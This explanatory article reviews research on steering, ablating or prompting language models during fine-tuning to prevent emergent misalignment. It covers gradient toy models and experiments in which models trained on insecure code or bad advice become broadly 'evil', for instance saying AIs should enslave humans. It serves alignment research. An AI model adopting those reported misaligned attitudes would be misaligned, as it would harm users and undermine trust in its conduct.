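# Why steering or ablating a model during training changes what it learns

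## What does it mean to steer or ablate a model while it is being trained?

Steering adds a vector to the numbers a language model computes on the way to its answer, and ablation deletes part of those numbers. Researchers mostly use both on finished models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied steering during fine-tuning instead, and Casademunt and colleagues did the same with ablation. Both groups removed the intervention after training. The resulting model has ordinary weights and nothing added, but it behaves differently from a model trained on the same examples without the intervention. The practical aim is usually to let a model learn a task from imperfect data without also picking up a bad general habit. Several later groups have found that this often works, at least in part, but researchers still disagree about why.

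### Fine-tuning, loss and gradient

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually questions paired with answers that the model should imitate. The score to improve is the next-token loss. For an answer with tokens x₁ to x_T it is

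L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise as that weight increases. Each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

The gradient depends on the model's current errors. If the model already predicts an answer with near certainty, the example barely changes the weights, however shocking its content. A temporary change to the computation that alters the errors also alters the update, even if the example is the same. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find training examples that erode a model's safety, because the text of these examples often looks harmless, but their gradients show how training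 on them would change the model.

Most of the experiments on these methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. The adapter is the product BA of two thin matrices, which together have far fewer parameters than W. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses rank 64, meaning that B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. Because the adapter is separate from W, researchers can attach it, freeze it or discard it.

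### Directions that carry a trait

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. A direction is another vector v of the same length. The residual stream vector h at a given layer and position has a component along v, which can be large or small, positive or negative. Much recent work on the internals of language models relies on the observation that such components often track something a person can name. For example, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that they could manipulate a model's refusals of harmful requests through a single direction.

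Character traits seem to work in a similar way. Chen and colleagues gave a recipe for extracting them in 2025 and called the result a persona vector; Grant and colleagues follow it for the trait "evil". They instruct a language model to play an evil character, put questions to it that invite evil answers, and have another model act as judge and keep only the answers that do show the trait. They collect answers without the trait by the same process. The model under study then reads both sets, and at each layer they average its activations over all the response tokens of each set. The trait direction is the difference between the averages:

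v = h̄(trait) − h̄(anti-trait)

Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as grammar and the chat format. Any other systematic difference between them remains, so v approximates the trait and may include unrelated differences. The usual check is to add v while the model writes and see whether the trait gets stronger. The effect depends on the layer where v is added. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) steered the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward unsafe advice and found that the rate of unsafe answers was highest when steering at a middle layer and far lower at early or late layers.

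When one direction would be too crude, some methods use a subspace spanned by several. The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then has to look through the features and pick out the unwanted ones.

### A narrow task and a broad character

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned the chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For instance, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans.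 This spread from a narrow harmful task to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Bad medical advice has the same effect. A typical training answer tells the user that starting an exercise routine and taking supplements immediately rules out donating blood. Turner and colleagues built this dataset and two others, on risky finance and extreme sports, in 2025. Models fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for models fine-tuned on medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice, measured on 168 prompts from outside the training domain.

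The 6,000 examples fit two different lessons: the model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay decent, or it could become the kind of assistant that harms its users. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created a harmless version of this ambiguity in *Inoculation Prompting* by rewriting the answers to a set of short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers picks up both habits and carries them over to unrelated questions. If someone wanted the model to learn only the capitals, no example in the data would separate them from the Spanish.

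In the coding case, the broad misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure examples but had the user ask for the vulnerabilities openly, say for teaching purposes. They suspect that the assistant's perceived intent in the training data matters more than the content of its messages. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that a fine-tuned o3-mini occasionally described its role in its written reasoning as a "bad boy persona", where the original model would have mentioned ChatGPT.

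### Why the broad solution comes more easily

If both solutions fit the data, something other than fit must explain why training so often produces the broad one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues have the most developed explanation. In 2025 they took models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each from differences of mean activations. The directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones). So training on separate narrow tasks appears to have strengthened the same general misalignment direction.

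In 2026 Soligo and colleagues compared the general solution with a narrow one that confines the bad behaviour to the training task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution is much easier to reach by Soligo and colleagues' measures of efficiency and stability. It also has lower loss and, according to Reddy and colleagues' summary, more influence on the distribution of text the model was pretrained on. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so one would expect it to settle on the solution that is more stable and has lower loss.

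Zhang and colleagues looked for an exception by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones and ones with restarts. No run reached an equal or lower training loss while behaving clearly better elsewhere, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the evaluation sample grew. The search covered only one setting, so it does not prove that no narrow solution exists, but it suggests that training will not reach one by chance.

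The usual training settings do not help much either. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models under many configurations and plotted the rate of bad behaviour inside the training domain against the rate outside it. After a probit transform, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, the points for each pair of domains fall close to one line, with an R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs they pooled. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither the LoRA rank nor weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted the slope for unsafe advice by more than 0.13. Such settings reduce the spread mainly because the model learns less of the task. Training only three late layers did reduce the slope for unsafe advice, by a median of 0.28 on the same model, but it made little difference for sycophancy.

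Gradients provide some evidence of the link between task and character. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had already learned to write insecure code and compared the gradient of each coding example with the gradients of the models' own harmful answers to non-coding questions. When one insecure example and one matched secure example were drawn at random, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers with probability 0.604 in the Qwen model and 0.865 in the Mistral model. Chance is 0.5, so the Qwen result is weak. Because both models had already changed, the results are better evidence that the two behaviours are linked after training than of how they became linked.

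There is also evidence that the broad solution is less inevitable than this suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. Where misalignment did appear, the models had on average learned 93% of the task beforehand, and Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept improving at the task while misalignment rose. Both groups found that learning the task comes first, but they disagree on whether the gap is long enough for early stopping to work. That may well vary with the model and the data.

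In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute how broadly the general solution applies. When they rewrote advice datasets as coding exercises with the same content, misalignment fell. Across all their format changes, it fell by an average of 52.5%. In their Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. The case for an easy broad solution is good for advice-style data like that of Turner and colleagues, but weaker for other data. A misalignment direction taken from one kind of data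 may therefore be the wrong one to steer along or ablate in a model trained on another kind.

### The interventions

If loss and ordinary settings do not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one, a trainer can try changing the conditions under which the model trains on the data. Four methods do this, and the baseline for each is undefended training, which means fine-tuning on the same data without any of the four.

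Preventative steering, a method from Chen and colleagues, adds a trait direction v to the residual stream h throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it at deployment. During training, h becomes h + εv, where ε sets the strength. Grant and colleagues add v at one layer and every token position, usually with ε = 2.

Ablation during training deletes the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, h becomes h − UUᵀh. Casademunt and colleagues' version, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), applies the deletion in both the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and the backward pass, which carries the gradient back through the layers.

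An inoculation prompt is an instruction to show the unwanted trait, used during training and removed afterwards. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained on code that cheats its tests, with instructions in the prompt to write such code.

An inoculation adapter does the same thing with weights. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the real task, and discard it at deployment.

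Steering at inference is a different operation, although the arithmetic looks the same. It adds v to a finished model's activations as the model writes, or subtracts v to suppress the trait. It involves no loss and leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model. Preventative steering computes the loss with εv already in the residual stream, so every weight update is based on the errors the model makes in that condition, and the updates remain after the vector is removed. The sign also differs, since suppressing evil at inference means steering away from it, whereas preventative steering pushes the model toward evil throughout training.

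Steering a model toward a trait during training can leave it with less of that trait than undefended training would, although one would expect the opposite. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, a model scored 33.3 for evil on a scale from 0 to 100 after preventative steering, against 91.7 after undefended training on the same data. It is odder still that ablation is also meant to leave the model with less of the trait, since it removes the trait direction while steering adds more of it.

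There are three possible explanations. In the explaining-away account, the added vector, prompt or adapter already supplies the unwanted content of the data, so changing the weights to supply it would do little to lower the loss. In the blocked-pathway account, which fits ablation best, the model cannot use the trait direction to lower its loss during training, so it has to learn the task another way. In the conditionalization account, the model learns the trait but ties it to the cue that was present in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports this account, reporting inoculated models that still misbehave under certain benign system prompts.

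## How can something removed after training change what the weights have learned?

All three explanations start from the fact that an intervention during training changes the model's errors, and therefore its weight updates. They differ on how the errors change, which a toy model with two adjustable numbers can illustrate. The toy model's numbers are arbitrary and are not estimates of anything in a real language model.

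### Two pathways and one error

Let the output y be the amount of some behaviour, such as bad medical advice, that the model shows on the training task. The data call for y = 1. Two pathways contribute to it, so y = p + q. The general pathway p is also active outside the training task, like a broadly malicious character. The narrow pathway q is active only on the task. Both start at 0, the loss is ½(1 − y)², and each training step changes them by

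Δp = 4ηe and Δq = ηe, where e = 1 − y is the remaining error

Here η is the step size, and the factors 4 and 1 are the gains of the two pathways. For example, a pathway has a gain of 4 when its weight w multiplies a signal of strength 2. Its contribution is then p = 2w, so gradient descent changes w by 2ηe and p by 4ηe. The larger gain represents Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is easier to reach.

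With η = 0.1, the first step raises p to 0.4 and q to 0.1. The error is now 0.5, so the second step adds 0.2 to p and 0.05 to q. The error halves with each step, and training ends at p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The split p = 0, q = 1 would fit the data equally well, but training doesn't reach it because the same error updates both pathways, and the general one changes four times as fast. Outside the task, where q is inactive, the model shows 0.8 of the behaviour.

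### Supplying part of the output

Suppose steering adds a fixed amount s to the output during training, so that y = p + q + s. The error now starts at 1 − s, and training ends at

p = 0.8(1 − s) and q = 0.2(1 − s)

With s = 0.5, the weights learn half as much as before, reaching p = 0.4 and q = 0.1. With s = 1, there is no error and they learn nothing. With s = 1.5, the output starts above the target, so the error is −0.5 and training moves the weights in the opposite direction, to p = −0.4 and q = −0.1. Once the trainer removes the vector, the model trained with s = 1.5 has less of the trait than it had before training.

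The same overshoot can reduce a trait that the model already has. Let p start at 0.5 and q at 0. Undefended training raises them to 0.9 and 0.1. With s = 1, the output starts at 1.5, and training lowers p to 0.1 and q to −0.1. With s = 0.5, the output starts at 1, so training changes nothing and the trait remains. An existing trait therefore shrinks only if the vector pushes the output above the training target. This may be relevant to Grant and colleagues' finding that steering removes far more of an existing trait than inoculation prompts do.

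Steering reduces the narrow and general pathways in the same proportion. The ratio of p to q is 4 to 1 at every s below 1, and at s = 1 the model learns neither. If the model could learn only the bad behaviour from the data, a perfect steering defence would amount to not training at all. Steering is useful when the data also contain something worth learning. We can represent this with a second output that should also reach 1 and has its own weight r, starting at 0. If the vector supplies a share c of this wanted output, r ends at 1 − c. A vector that carries only the trait has c = 0, so r reaches 1. With c = 0.3, r reaches only 0.7, and the wanted output falls from 1 to 0.7 when the trainer removes the vector. Trait directions can include unrelated content, so some loss of wanted learning is likely.

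Wichers and colleagues published a similar model for inoculation prompts. They assume that training with the prompt present brings a trait to the level T* that the data reward. If the prompt already elicits the level T_s before training, the change that remains without the prompt is

k(T* − T_s)

where k is the share of the training effect that carries over to the neutral context. Setting T* = 1, T_s = s and k = 1 gives 1 − s, the total in the toy model. They tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini with training answers that showed two traits at once. When playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one, asking for brevity during training kept nearly all the playfulness and removed almost all the brevity. When empathy was wanted and playfulness unwanted, asking for playfulness suppressed both, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. That is a wanted output with a large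 c. They also saw a case of overshoot. They don't claim accurate predictions in every setting, but the formula gives trainers a cheap way to compare prompts: measure what each one elicits before paying for a training run.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general version for training on preferences, where a reward favours some answers and a penalty keeps the model close to the original. Write π₀ for the original model's distribution over answers y to a prompt x, and π* for the best distribution under that reward and penalty. Then

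log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

The score cᵢ measures how strongly the answer shows concept i, β sets the size of the penalty, and K does not depend on the answer. Each rewarded concept adds its own term, so if a steering vector or prompt already accounts for the sycophancy term, training only has to account for the others. Bhalla and colleagues treat correcting the reward and filtering the data as other ways to remove the same term. The decomposition assumes that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent, but empathy and playfulness were not.

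### Closing a pathway

Ablation removes p from the output and from the gradient, so during training y = q. The narrow pathway must produce the whole output, so q ends at 1 while p stays at 0. When the trainer removes the ablation, the model shows the full behaviour on the task and none of it elsewhere. This is the narrow solution that undefended training does not reach. Unlike steering, ablation leaves an existing trait unchanged. If p starts at 0.5, it is still 0.5 after training, and the output on the task rises to 1.5 without the ablation.

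All of this depends on the trainer having found every general pathway. If the trainer missed a second one with gain 1, it would share the error equally with q, so each would end at 0.5 and half the behaviour would leak out of the task through the missed pathway. With a gain of 4, the leak would be 0.8, the same as without ablation.

The deletion also has to apply to the backward pass. Suppose the code subtracts p from the output as a constant, so p still receives its gradient. Only the growth of q reduces the error, but p grows four times as much as q at every step. By the time q reaches 1, p has reached 4. Outside the task, the finished model shows five times as much of the behaviour as it would after undefended training. An ordinary projection avoids this problem, because the derivative of h − UUᵀh removes the same component from the gradient.

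One can also do the reverse and freeze a pathway, keeping its output but withholding its gradient. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes such experiments on networks with two pathways, in which the other pathway had to learn only the part of the target that the frozen one didn't produce. In the toy model, freezing p at 0.5 leaves q at 0.5. This is the same effect on q as steering with s = 0.5, whereas deleting p forces q to learn the whole target.

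### Tying the behaviour to a cue

To model the third explanation, we add a pathway m, with a gain of 5, that is active only when a certain cue is present, such as a sentence in the training prompt. The cue is present throughout training, so y = p + q + m, and the three pathways split the target in proportion to their gains: p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and m = 0.5. Without the cue, the behaviour has a strength of 0.5 on the task and 0.4 elsewhere. Restoring the cue restores the full behaviour on the task.

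Before training, this cue had no effect on the output. It could be any recognisable feature of the prompt, related to the trait or not. In Wichers and colleagues' formula, this case corresponds to k = 0.5, because the change without the cue is half the change with it. They estimated k for eight traits under four combinations of training data and prompt, and found it close to 1, or a little lower where effects were large. This suggests that training effects mostly carried over. The estimates are less informative about the inoculated trait itself, because when inoculation works, that trait barely changes in either context, and the ratio of two small changes is uninformative.

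Supply and cue can operate in the same run. With both s = 0.5 and the cue pathway, p ends at 0.2, q at 0.05 and m at 0.25. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mixture for inoculation prompts. In their account, the prompt reduces the pressure to learn a trait by narrowing the gap between how much the model initially shows it and how much the training data show it, but the model may still learn to show the trait in response to a contextual trigger.

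### What to test

The table compares the models after training, with the vector, ablation or cue removed. It assumes that the vector contains none of the wanted output and that the cue pathway competes for that output on equal terms.

| During training | Error at the first step | General pathway p | Narrow pathway q | Wanted output r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Steering, s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
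| Ablation of p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue pathway, gain 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Ablation is the easiest to recognise. If blocking the general pathway forces the model to learn the task another way, the narrow behaviour should be stronger than after undefended training. If the steering vector already keeps the loss low, both the narrow and broad behaviours should be weaker.

Steering and the cue leave the same values of p and q, so a test of the bad behaviour alone can't distinguish them, but a test of the wanted output can. The cue pathway takes over part of everything the data teach and weakens all of it equally, while steering weakens only what the vector contains. At the start of training, a vector or prompt that supplies the trait also lowers the loss before the weights have changed, whereas an arbitrary cue doesn't. Riché and colleagues report such a drop when they attach an inoculation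 adapter. If conditionalization were the whole explanation, a neutral sentence should protect the model just as well as an instruction to show the trait.

Restoring the training condition returns both the cue-trained model and the steered model to y = 1. The steered model gets there because its weights supply 0.5 and the vector supplies the other 0.5. If a trait returns when someone restores an inoculation prompt, that alone doesn't show that training tied the trait to the prompt, because the same prompt would have elicited some of the trait from the original model. The trait appearing under prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, but elicit none of the trait from the original model, would be better evidence.

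### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the toy model's update rule in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals. Under this rule, each signal's association with an outcome changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the summed prediction of all the signals present. The rule explains why, as Leon Kamin discovered, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because it already expects the food. Psychologists call this effect blocking, but despite the name, it corresponds to explaining away, not to the blocked-pathway account.

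*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) shows that the effect depends on learning from error. It analyses linear transformers, simplified relatives of the networks behind language models, under different learning rules. A Hebbian rule strengthens an association by the same amount at every pairing, however well the model already predicts the outcome, so it produces no blocking. The delta rule, which adjusts the association according to the remaining error, does produce blocking. The simulations in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) also reproduce the overshoot. When several fully learned signals are presented together, their joint prediction exceeds 1 and each loses strength, just as p fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

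In machine learning, the closest ancestor of these methods comes from work on dataset bias, meaning superficial patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a deliberately limited bias-only model. For questions about images, it saw the type of question and never the image, so it could learn only that certain answers are common. They then trained the main model in combination with it:

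p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The main model's distribution over answers is p, the bias-only model's is b, and the loss depends on their combination, p̂. Gradients update only the main model, which is then used alone at test time. When b already predicts the answer, the main model has little left to learn from that example. On a test set in which the common answers had changed, the best method of combining the two models scored 12 points higher than ordinary training. An inoculation adapter works the same way, with frozen weights in place of the bias-only model.

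He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently developed the same method and worked out its gradient. Suppose the main model is still undecided among three possible answers. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct answer's score is 1 minus its current probability, or about 0.67. If the biased model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the two models combined do too, and the gradient falls to 0.1. It approaches zero as the biased model becomes certain of the correct answer, and it is the same as in ordinary training if the biased model is uninformative. He, Zha and Wang tested this by adding a feature that gave away the label in training but not at test. Ordinary models deteriorated sharply once most training examples contained the feature, while the accuracy of models trained with the new method stayed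 similar. On normal test data, the new method did somewhat worse, partly because examples that the biased model predicts well contribute less to training.

They also explain why they didn't delete the biased features. A word like "not" can be a shortcut to the answer, but it also carries meaning that the model needs. The problem is how the feature relates to the label. The same objection applies to ablating a trait direction that the model needs for the task.

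Clark and colleagues also found overshoot. In one synthetic dataset, a token at the start of the text usually revealed which of three classes was correct. A second token marked the 20% of examples where the first token was random. On those examples, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class the first token indicated, whereas a model that ignored that token would assign 33%. The main model had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution where that contribution was unreliable. This corresponds to s = 1.5, but the main model overshot only on examples it could identify from the second token. Scaling the bias-only model's contribution by a learned weight fixed the problem, raising the figure to 34.5%. However, the main model could then set the weight to zero and learn the bias itself, which sometimes happened.

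A model can give unbiased outputs while its internals still encode the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the more strongly a method pushed a language model toward unbiased predictions, the more bias they could read from its internal representations. Similarly, after the existing trait in the toy model shrank to p = 0.1 and q = −0.1, the output on the task was zero, but only because two contributions cancelled.

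Related work studied the competition between features without any added model. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which learning frequent features leaves too little gradient for learning rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength. They give the example of a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to follow the arrows predicts every move correctly, so it has no error left from which to learn chess.

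Pezeshki and colleagues treated gradient starvation as a defect. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but mostly contradicted it at test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test digits. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps a strong feature from removing all the error, raised this to 68.4%. Preventative steering uses the same effect deliberately: the added vector reduces the error that would otherwise train the weights to produce the trait. Recent work on language models describes similar effects. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy, frequent tokens dominate training before the model learns the rarer ones that matter. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a simplified analysis of safety training suggests that the model reduces its loss by learning stock features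 of refusals before it learns to judge what a request means.

### What the toy model leaves out

The pathways in the toy model grow at fixed gains, but in a network with several layers, a pathway's contribution is a product of weights, so its growth also depends on its current size. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed this for networks that are linear except for switches that turn pathways on and off. The pathways race to reduce a shared error, and those that serve many tasks learn faster because more examples train them, which is one possible reason for a general pathway to have the higher gain. The result depends on small initial weights. Networks that started with large weights still fitted their training data but did not form the shared representation.

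In the toy model, suppose each step is also proportional to the pathway's current size, so that Δp = 4ηpe and Δq = ηqe, and both pathways start at 0.001. Undefended training now ends near p = 0.994 and q = 0.006, so the general pathway accounts for almost all of the trait. With s = 1.5, p shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. The model therefore still predicts that more supply leaves less of the trait, but no longer predicts a negative trait. LoRA adapters are products of two matrices, so their gains also change during training.

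Real pathways also share features. If ablating p also halves the signal that q relies on, the gain of q falls to a quarter, and the undiscovered general pathway accounts for 0.8 of the behaviour during training instead of 0.5. Ablating a direction that overlaps with the task can make the ablation leakier and the task harder to learn.

A language model has a separate error for every token in every example, while a steering vector is usually the same everywhere. Suppose the target is y = 1 for half the examples and y = 0 for the other half. A vector with s = 1 leaves no error on the first half and an error of −1 on the second. When the same weights are used for both halves, the average error is −0.5 and training pushes against the trait, even though the vector is no stronger than the bad examples require. The strength at which steering goes from too weak to too strong therefore depends on the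 whole dataset, and researchers have to look for it in the gradients of the actual model.

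## Does steering reverse the training signal?

At the strength Grant and colleagues normally use, ε = 2, the evil vector slightly raises the model's loss on evil training data, so it can't protect the model merely by leaving it little to learn. It may instead reverse the training signal, as in the toy model, where the error changed sign and training weakened the trait when the added amount s exceeded the target. If so, the training signal along the trait direction should strengthen the trait without the vector and weaken it with the vector. A trainer can check this before training starts, with one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred examples.

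### Measuring the signal

Fine-tuning uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but the same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the activations. Let hₜ be the residual stream vector at token position t in some layer. The negative gradient, −∂L/∂hₜ, is the direction in which a small change to hₜ would lower the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues take the cosine similarity between this direction and the trait direction v, and average it over the tokens that follow the prompt:

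C(v) = meanₜ cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v)

If C is positive, moving the activations towards the trait would lower the loss, so the signal is amplifying. If C is negative, the signal is attenuating.

They measured the training signal, C, on evil training examples at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. C was 0.0122 without a defence and −0.0214 with the evil vector added, so steering reversed its sign. With inoculation prompts, C was close to zero, at 0.0023. That figure averages over a bank of three prompts requesting evil behaviour for each example, whereas training draws one prompt from the bank at random. Prompts that asked for neutral answers did not reduce C, which was 0.0145.

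Adding a random vector of the same length also produces an attenuating signal along that vector's direction, as expected, since the model could lower its loss by undoing the disturbance. But there was almost no signal along the random direction before the vector was added, and adding it hardly changed the signal along the evil direction. Training counteracts any added vector, but this weakens a trait only if the vector points along that trait's direction.

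These cosines are so small that a gradient with a cosine of 0.0122 to v has only about 0.015% of its squared length along v. Even the change that steering makes to the gradient lies mostly in other directions. Grant and colleagues split this change into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The first component accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the change, but its cosine with the evil direction was only 0.254. By their calculation, less than 8% of the change lies along the evil direction. The change caused by prompts was more spread out, with 38.9% in the first component. A reversal this small matters only if the trait is unusually sensitive to it, so the measurement needs a causal test.

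It also needs a second check, because training changes weights and not activations. A weight update computed from one token moves the activations at every other token too. For a small step of size η,

Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₖ Jₜ Jₖᵀ ∂L/∂hₖ

where Jₜ contains the derivatives of hₜ with respect to the weights, and k runs over all token positions. The activations need not move in the direction that −∂L/∂hₜ indicates. To see where they do move, the researchers took one plain gradient step on each of 100 evil examples, with and without the vector, and then measured the activations with the vector removed. At layers 20 and 24, steering turned the movement away from the evil direction in every example, and at layer 16 in 88% of them. Inoculation prompts did so in 93% of examples at the two later layers and 67% at layer 16. The real runs train LoRA adapters with a different optimiser, so this supports the approximation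 without proving it for those runs.

Measurements of the finished models are consistent with this. Compared with the original model, undefended training moved the average activation 5.7 units towards the evil direction, and training with the prompt bank moved it 2.2 units. Preventative steering moved it 7.0 units in the opposite direction.

### Why the signal fades

The reversal is strongest at the start of training. On a sample of 100 examples, the signal with the vector present rose from −0.0226 before training to −0.0040 at the end. In the undefended run, the signal fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. With prompts, it stayed close to zero, going from 0.0016 to −0.0047.

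The training signal also fades in the toy model. With s = 1.5, the weights end up contributing −0.5, which brings the output back to its target of 1 and leaves no error. If the trainer then removes the vector, the error is 1.5, larger than the error of 1 before training. Grant and colleagues found a similar increase in the steered language model, where the amplifying signal, measured without the vector, grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over the run. Later fine-tuning on the same examples without the vector would therefore start with a stronger push towards evil than the original model had.

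### Forcing the sign

To test whether the sign matters, the same researchers left the vector out and altered the gradient directly. Let g be the negative gradient at one token and a its component along the trait direction. They replaced a with −|a| to make the component attenuating, or with |a| to make it amplifying, and left the rest of g unchanged. They did this at every token and after every layer for one pass through the 4,681 training examples.

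Without manipulation, the model scored 90.0 for evil. Forcing the component to attenuate cut this to 0.5, and forcing it to amplify raised it to 96.1. The same manipulations along a random direction left the score between 91 and 92. Training on harmless answers, none of which showed the trait, normally leaves the score at 0.0, but forced amplification raised it to 97.7. The sign of this small component can therefore determine whether a model becomes evil.

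However, the manipulation is much cruder than steering. Grant and colleagues had a judge model score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Forced amplification lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 on the evil data, and the model trained on harmless data scored 47.5. Many of those evil answers were therefore also badly formed. Attenuation left coherence at 81.8 after one epoch, but after three epochs coherence fell to zero and the average activation along the evil direction went from −22.8 to −859.8.

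Ordinary steering moved the same average only to −30.2, where it settled. As the weights adapt to the vector, some tokens still push the activation one way and some the other, until the pushes cancel. Forcing every token to push the same way prevents this cancellation. Steering with ε at 100 or more also caused a collapse. The fall from 90.0 to 0.5 is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but little evidence about how much protection a sensible steering strength should give.

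### How much of the protection depends on it

A more direct test keeps steering on and deletes the gradient component along the trait direction. If steering worked only by reversing the training signal, it would then stop working. In Grant and colleagues' one-epoch runs, deleting the component raised the steered model's evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. Training without steering gave 90.0, so about 70% of the protection survived. Manipulating a random direction moved the steered model's score by at most 7.4 points, so the deletion probably did weaken the protection, although the error bars cover only variation across sampled answers, not across repeated training runs.

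Steering also changes the gradient in other directions, which may account for the rest of the protection. The trait direction is only an estimate, and the model may represent evil along several directions that partly overlap with it. Deleting the component along v without any defence hardly prevents the trait, so the model can learn the trait without an amplifying signal along v, even though such a signal is enough to teach it.

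For inoculation prompts, the same deletion changed the evil score from 1.2 to 1.1, so their protection doesn't depend on this component, even though the prompts bring it close to zero. Forced amplification overrode both defences on evil data, raising the score to 91.5 with steering and 90.7 with prompts. On harmless data, it never raised the steered model's score above 1.0, but it raised the score of the model with prompts to 73.6.

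Grant and colleagues tested one version of the idea that a prompt is just a more complicated steering vector. They measured the average activation shift their prompts caused at each layer, then added those shifts during training in place of the prompts. The model ended with an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts, so the vectors did protect it. But the gradient with the vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.428 with the gradient with the prompts, less than the 0.665 between the prompts' gradient and the undefended one. The vectors may have exaggerated the shift, because a shift at an early layer carries over to later layers, where the researchers added it again. Better-matched vectors might behave more like a prompt.

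### Weakening a trait the model already has

If steering reverses the training signal, training with steering should weaken a trait the model already has. Merely leaving the weights little to learn would not do that. In the toy model, removing the error left an existing trait unchanged, and only an error of the opposite sign weakened it.

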